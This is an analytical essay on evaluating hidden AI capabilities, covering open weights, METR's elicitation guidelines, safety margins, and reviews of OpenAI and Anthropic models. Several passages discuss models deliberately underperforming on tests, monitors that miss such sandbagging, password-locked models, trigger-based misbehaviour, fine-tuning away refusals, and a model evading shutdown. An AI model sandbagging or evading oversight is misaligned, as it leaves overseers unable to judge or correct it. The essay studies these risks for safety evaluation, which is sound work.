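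Better training methods could make the jump bigger than it looks. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a made-up example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. Suppose researchers could run only small experiments during the pause and measured a gain of 1.1. They would expect a run with 27 times the computing power to be worth about 30 times as much as before, but it would be worth 108 times as much. On the other hand, researchers might discard a method that barely helps in small experiments and never learn what it can do in large ones. Davidson thinks this probably has only a small effect on whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development, which was his question. But the possibility matters for a pause, because researchers would be left mainly with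 small experiments.

A slower pace could also suit the companies that call for it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2026 that the industry must "pace the frontier". Ben Thompson, who writes about the strategy of technology companies, accepts in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that the motive is safety but thinks the proposal would also solve several business problems. He argues that rapid improvement in models has created overhangs, including a stock of ability that customers don't yet use, and that slower progress would give the leading companies time to reduce them. Thompson rejects the idea that fear of catastrophe should hold back innovation.

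Thompson's discussion of scaffolds suggests why the companies might want that time. Earlier in 2026 he had argued that Anthropic and OpenAI would earn large profits because an agent works best when the same company builds the model and the scaffold. He has since become less sure. He built his own scaffold, with difficulty, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella told him that Microsoft now uses one scaffold with models from several companies. If anyone can build the product around the model, a developer can't count on profiting from its model's unused abilities.

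The idea fits a remark in *On Overhangs and Technological Change*, that those already on top would almost always prefer change slow enough to avoid an upheaval. But a slowdown would serve some of the companies' interests and harm others, because it would give both customers and competitors time to catch up with the leading models. A company could also profit from a slowdown whether or not it made anyone safer. Some people favour pacing for the sake of speed, including Venkatesh Rao (2026), who sums up his position in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

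If Thompson is right that customers leave much of the models' ability unused, a slowdown would mainly help people adopt what they already know about. It would do less to uncover abilities that nobody has discovered, unless somebody also funded a search for them. Searching also has drawbacks. Alfour argues that if organisations such as METR elicit abilities poorly, they make models look safer than they are, and if they elicit them well in public, they help everyone build more capable systems. They could partly avoid this problem by publishing a model's score but not the method, although the score would then be harder for other researchers to check.

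### Models that nobody can recall

Developers can withdraw a dangerous model only while they control its weights. If users reach the model through a company's own service, the company can block certain requests, retrain the model or shut it down. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy. The company can't see what people do with those copies, and a little fine-tuning is often enough to remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

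People can therefore keep looking for new abilities for as long as they want. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that would take an expected ten years to find. If the company withdraws the model after one year, the chance that somebody will have found the ability is about 10%. If the weights stay in circulation for 20 years and people keep trying at the same rate, the chance is 86%. In practice most users would move on to newer models, which would lower the second figure. But better tools, cheaper computing and newer AI systems that could search the old weights automatically would raise it.

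Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that later post-training or scaffolds could make a released model much more dangerous, and that no developer can match the efforts of the whole research community. It also points out that a model might do better with strategies no person would use than by imitating human demonstrations. So a developer that fine-tuned its model only on expert demonstrations before release could underestimate the model's abilities, and someone else might find the better strategy years later.

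The commenter who doubted that the overall gap was growing agreed that this was a serious concern. They thought people could plausibly, with a decent amount of effort, get much more help with biological weapons from existing models than ordinary use suggests. This would make open models more dangerous than they seem, though the commenter thought the benefits might still outweigh the risks.

Open weights help researchers find hidden abilities. Nearly all the experiments on locked models and small parameter changes used open weights, because researchers can't edit the activations of a model they reach only through a company's website. Outsiders may also find a dangerous ability early enough for the next developer to check for it before release.

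The harm from a late discovery depends on what else has changed. If newer models can already do the same thing without special effort, a hidden skill in an old one adds little danger. Defenders may also have had time to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that the old model could exploit. Preparing would be harder where protection takes years to build, as with vaccines against an engineered disease. In those cases, a skill that nobody noticed at release could still be dangerous when somebody found it, and the developer would have no way to take the model back.

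## What a test based on elicitation can establish

Developers therefore try to judge before release how dangerous a model is. The usual evidence is a test in which people try hard to make the model do something dangerous. If they fail, the developer argues that users will fail too. The argument has five steps:

1. The developer names an outcome it wants to prevent, such as an attack on a power company's computers.
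2. Testers build tasks that stand in for this outcome, because they can't attack a real power company.
3. They use the best prompts, tools and training they can manage and record the model's best score.
4. They assume that nobody else will get much more out of the model than they did.
5. They infer from the score that the model couldn't bring about the real outcome.

A success at step 3 shows that the model can do the task, unless it got lucky or had memorised the answer. A failure shows only that the methods these testers tried didn't work. The best score they got is therefore a lower bound on the model's true best performance. The testers want an upper bound, a level that the model's performance will never exceed. They can infer one from their results only by making the assumption in step 4, and the evidence for that assumption has to come from outside the test.

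Repeated attempts can reduce some of the uncertainty. If 300 attempts with one method all fail, testers can be fairly confident that it works less than about 1% of the time. They learn nothing about other methods, and 1% may not be low enough. A method that works once in 1,000 attempts would probably fail all 300 times, but users who tried it 100,000 times would succeed about 100 times.

How reasonable step 4 is depends on who might misuse the model. A hundred full-time testers probably outnumber the lone criminals they stand in for, and most are probably more skilled. But they can't match everyone who might ever download a model with public weights. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the testers can repeat their tests whenever somebody publishes a better method, which is roughly when the criminals would learn of it.

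### METR's guidelines

In 2024 METR published example guidelines for trying hard enough to elicit a model's abilities. The aim is a score that reflects what the model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without requiring testers to do all of that work.

Testers begin by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, if the developer hasn't done so, and give it the best scaffold available. They divide their tasks into a development set and a test set. They improve the agent on the development tasks and keep the test tasks for the final measurement, since an agent tuned on particular tasks may do unusually well on those and badly on others. Then they read through the agent's failures and sort them into three kinds:

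| Kind of failure | Example | What testers do about it in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, with a fix that works on almost any task | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or hands in an unchecked answer with plenty of tokens left | Repair it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| Trade-off: easy to fix on one task, but the fix may do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Repair it as if it were spurious, or work on it beforehand and accept what remains |
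| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure |

Refusals count as spurious failures because a little fine-tuning can remove them. The testers fix spurious failures and rerun the development tasks until none are left. They must also address every other major type of failure, or at least the five most important if new types keep appearing.

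Several checks can reveal poor elicitation. An agent should do better on easy tasks than on hard ones, so a low success rate on easy tasks is suspicious. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks is a sign that the testers tuned the agent too narrowly. METR also suggests running the whole procedure on a password-locked model. If the elicitation works, the lock shouldn't affect the final score. Somebody also has to read every test run that fell short of full marks and write down why it did, so that an outsider can check how the failures were sorted.

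At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. METR doesn't ask them to rule out better methods that nobody knows of, so the declaration leaves out undiscovered abilities almost by definition. Another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produces large gains within a week. METR would ideally have a second team try to beat the score, and would later compare the model's performance with what the testers had projected. If evaluators did this routinely, they would learn how often step 4 is wrong.

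Sorting failures into real and spurious ones is the weakest part of the test. METR acknowledges that treating real failures as spurious can make a model look more capable than it is, and a developer that wants a low score has an incentive to treat spurious failures as real. Honest testers could make the same mistake. METR's examples of real failures include trouble fitting the necessary information from a long task into the text a model can read at once. But automatic summarising in Wang and colleagues' medical scaffold helped a Qwen model overcome this problem. Testers without that feature might have recorded most of the model's failures as real. METR had not done a full evaluation under these rules when it published them, and it called its recommendations informed guesses.

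### Prompting or fine-tuning for the task

Testers often prompt a "helpful-only" version of a model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. This is convenient because they can use the same version to test every dangerous ability. It works if whatever makes the model hold back also appears during the helpful-only training. A general reluctance to do harm will appear as long as the developer includes some dangerous requests. But if a model holds back only on a few sensitive tasks, the training may include none of them, and the model will then still hold back on those tasks.

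Fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task deals with such habits more directly, but only if the model underperforms on the training tasks in the same way as on the test tasks and the training penalises it for doing so.

Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks and pick five at random for training. If the model holds back only when the task is to collude with another AI system, this task has a 50% chance of ending up in the test set, where training can't correct the problem. Testers could make the training tasks more like the test tasks, but that might teach the model something new. Even GPT-2 could probably learn to behave badly whenever "2024" appears in its prompt, so success after such training would show little about what a model could do before it.

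Training on human demonstrations penalises underperformance only if the demonstrations are at least as good as the model's own best work, and people may not know what that work looks like. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, AI agents asked for their current score about eight times as often as human experts did, and an agent that learned to work like a person might do worse. Reinforcement learning avoids imitation, but it can reward only what the model tries. If a model never tries a promising approach, testers have to think of it and suggest it.

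In the experiments on locked models, prompting sometimes recovered more than fine-tuning and sometimes less, so testers who can run both should do so and report the higher score. Those experiments can't show how well either method works on abilities that nobody has seen, because researchers can only hide an ability they already know how to bring out.

### Working out a margin

A safety margin allows for the gains testers expect other people to make. In the protocol METR (2024) published alongside the guidelines, testers measure a score, adjust it for later elicitation or further training, and compare the result with a danger line. The line can depend on the decision, so a developer might set one for using a model internally and another for releasing it.

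A model might complete 30% of a set of dangerous tasks when the developer's limit is 50%. METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4 offers two possible adjustments. Both come from 2023 models on tasks that weren't especially dangerous, so they show how the method works rather than what margin to use today.

| Expected source of improvement | Gain METR measured | Adjusted score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
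| More post-training by the developer | 26 points | 56% | Over the line |
| Prompts, tools and extra computation from outsiders | 8 points | 38% | Under the line |

The same test result leads to opposite decisions depending on who is expected to improve the model. If outsiders can use the model only through the company's service, the smaller figure is more relevant for them. METR's final score had an error range of about 6 points either way, so even its upper end was 44%. The developer can still improve the model, but it can also retest the model before releasing it. If the developer publishes the weights, or somebody steals them, other people can do the post-training and nobody has to retest the model.

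Neither figure applies directly to a new model. The 26-point gain is measured from the base model, and a finished product already includes it. Ordinary post-training therefore seems unlikely to produce a second gain of that size, though a new kind of training could. But METR thought there might be more room for improvement on dangerous tasks, because developers hadn't already optimised for them.

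Adding percentage points is also an arbitrary choice. Going from 5% to 30% multiplies the odds of success by about eight. If later post-training multiplied the odds by the same factor for a model that starts at 30%, its score would reach about 78%, not 56%.

Small gains can look much larger on another scale. METR's protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 covers 4 to 16 minutes, and so on, with each level four times longer than the one before. Adding up the model's success rates at all the levels gives a number L, which converts into a length of task:

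H = 4^L minutes

A model with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels has an L of 3.34 and an H of about 1.7 hours. If a better scaffold raises the last two rates to 80% and 50%, and the model also starts to succeed on 30% of the tasks one level higher, L rises to 4.34 and H to 6.8 hours. METR's only rule of thumb for this measure, a cautious one, was that a substantial risk of catastrophe was unlikely if H was below one hour, even after training with four times as much computation.

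### What evaluators could conclude about real models

METR tested OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in 2024. They did no better on its tasks than the best public models it had evaluated, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities" because the models seemed good at reasoning and planning, a little work on the scaffold had improved their performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR ran out of time to fix them, apparently after about ten days, so the scores alone may understate what the models could do.

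When METR later tested o1 itself, it had an earlier version than the one OpenAI released. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes that test AI models, also studied o1 before release and warned that an updated version might give different results.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it no longer relied on the test score alone. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then estimated how far OpenAI might get in the next six months, accounting for uncertainty in both this figure and the growth rate of time horizons, and for the possibility that OpenAI had already had an equally capable model for 60 days. The resulting range reached about 13 hours, and METR chose 20 hours as a more cautious limit. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon was too short for a model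 to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on its own while people tried to shut it down.

The limit was about seven times the measured horizon, a large but not enormous margin. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a larger token budget alone produced a gain of about that size. METR had looked for such gains and found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max benefited only modestly from more than 5 million tokens per attempt, and that OpenAI's own Codex scaffold did worse than METR's. Removing seven faulty tasks and counting successful cheating as legitimate raised the horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, still far below the 20-hour limit.

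METR also needed answers that only OpenAI could give. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR had introduced a checklist for this purpose with GPT-5. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI stated that it hadn't artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results, and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true and didn't verify them. They matter because a developer may know much better ways to use its model than an outsider does. But even completely honest answers can't rule out better methods that nobody, including OpenAI, has found.

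METR also could not rule out that the model had deliberately done badly. It examined 81 records of the model's reasoning and found no sign of this. The monitoring program that helped with the search had caught 79% of artificial examples in earlier work, so it would probably miss some real ones. METR also had little time. On 12 November OpenAI reported a bug that might have affected the results. METR collected new results and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days after learning of the bug.

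A different problem arises when a model passes nearly all the tests. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, because it couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. By then, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were too easy to show this. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Employees have the advantage of seeing a model do real work rather than artificial tasks, but they can judge only the uses they have tried. METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but agreed with its conclusion because of evidence gathered after the model's release. Public use had provided some of the evidence that safety tests are meant to provide, but too late to affect the decision to release.

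Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers the danger that a model might secretly work against people. It first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which are roughly the abilities needed to do harm without getting caught. Anthropic lists as one limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its training of the models to behave well, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic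 had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

Undiscovered abilities matter more when people are safe mainly because a model isn't capable enough to do much harm, since discovering a surprising new skill then removes the main reason to think they are safe. The same discovery need not be a disaster if good safeguards would contain the model even at its most capable.

METR had much more access for its next review, including extensive private data. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic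 removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations even for those who saw it. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### What companies and the EU have promised

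The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed public commitments on elicitation. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to use state-of-the-art elicitation, to match the methods realistic misusers could use, and to reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. They must also apply a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. The code doesn't quantify this margin, so two companies could sign it and reach different verdicts on the model that scored 30%.

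The code also covers retesting. A company has to update its report to regulators if new tools, more post-training or extra computing time materially change what a model can do. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report at least every six months.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. OpenAI promised to test model versions that rarely refuse, use the best available scaffolds, and reassess when elicitation methods improve. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

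A promise to retest is worth less if a bad result doesn't require any action. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic now issues periodic risk reports that cover several models. METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than a single assessment of each model at its public release, at least for the risk of models acting against people's wishes.

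### Remedies and their costs

Retesting is the simplest remedy, because the tasks already exist and testers only have to add the new scaffold or training method. METR designed its 2024 protocol so that a small team could complete it in about a month for a few million dollars. At $3 million per test, testing ten models twice a year would cost $60 million. A leading company could afford that, but a university that publishes an open model could not. A month is also a long time when developers replace their models every few months. It would make sense to run a cheaper version whenever a new scaffold clearly raises scores on ordinary tasks, and the full version only if scores on the cheaper one jump.

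Retesting helps most while the developer still controls the weights and can act on the result. Once the weights are public, it can only provide a warning.

Outside evaluators could find more if they had fuller access to models. The OpenAI service that METR had to use to fine-tune GPT-4 allowed training on examples but not reinforcement learning. With the weights, evaluators could also try steering. Developers have good reason to hesitate to share the weights, which are their most valuable property and which a thief could use to do a lot of damage. Evaluators could work on the developer's own computers, which reduces this risk but leaves the evaluators dependent on the company they are checking. Successful fine-tuning also produces a model that is unusually good at the dangerous task, and somebody has to keep it secure or delete it.

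A company could also offer a bounty to anyone who gets a model well above its reported score. Many people with different habits would try methods that a small team might never think of, and the company would pay only for successes. This could work well for programming or office tasks. For biological weapons, it would mean paying strangers to look for an ability that everyone hopes the model lacks. The organisers could use harmless stand-in tasks, which would be less realistic, or admit only vetted people, which would reduce the number of attempts. They would also have to count the attempts, because an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability if hardly anyone tried.

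Wider margins need no new experiments, but they cause false alarms. With a danger line at 50% and a margin of 26 points, a company would have to treat every model that scores above 24% as dangerous, including one whose true best was 38%. METR said in 2024 that a company whose model crosses a cautious line should often pause and develop better tests instead of going straight to expensive safeguards. But METR also warned that a company under pressure to release its model could design the new tests to give the result it wants, so independent experts would need to examine them.

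Evaluators could choose margins less arbitrarily if they recorded how much each model's score rose after its safety test, instead of relying on two figures for GPT-4. Suppose they followed 20 models and set the margin at the largest rise so far. If the next model were no different in kind from those 20, its rise would have about a 5% chance (1 in 21) of exceeding the margin. A new type of model might well be different in kind, as o1-preview was, so the margin would be only a minimum.

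The objection that better elicitation spreads dangerous abilities applies to some methods more than others. Companies will develop better general-purpose scaffolds anyway, because customers pay for them, so an evaluator who publishes one adds little danger. But a set of training examples that restores a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses has few legitimate buyers and would be very useful to someone who wanted to cause harm. Evaluators could publish general methods and give the specific ones only to developers and government testers.

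Secrecy makes conclusions harder to check, however, and companies can have commercial as well as safety reasons for it. Anthropic said its cuts to the November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which at least lets readers see how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust.
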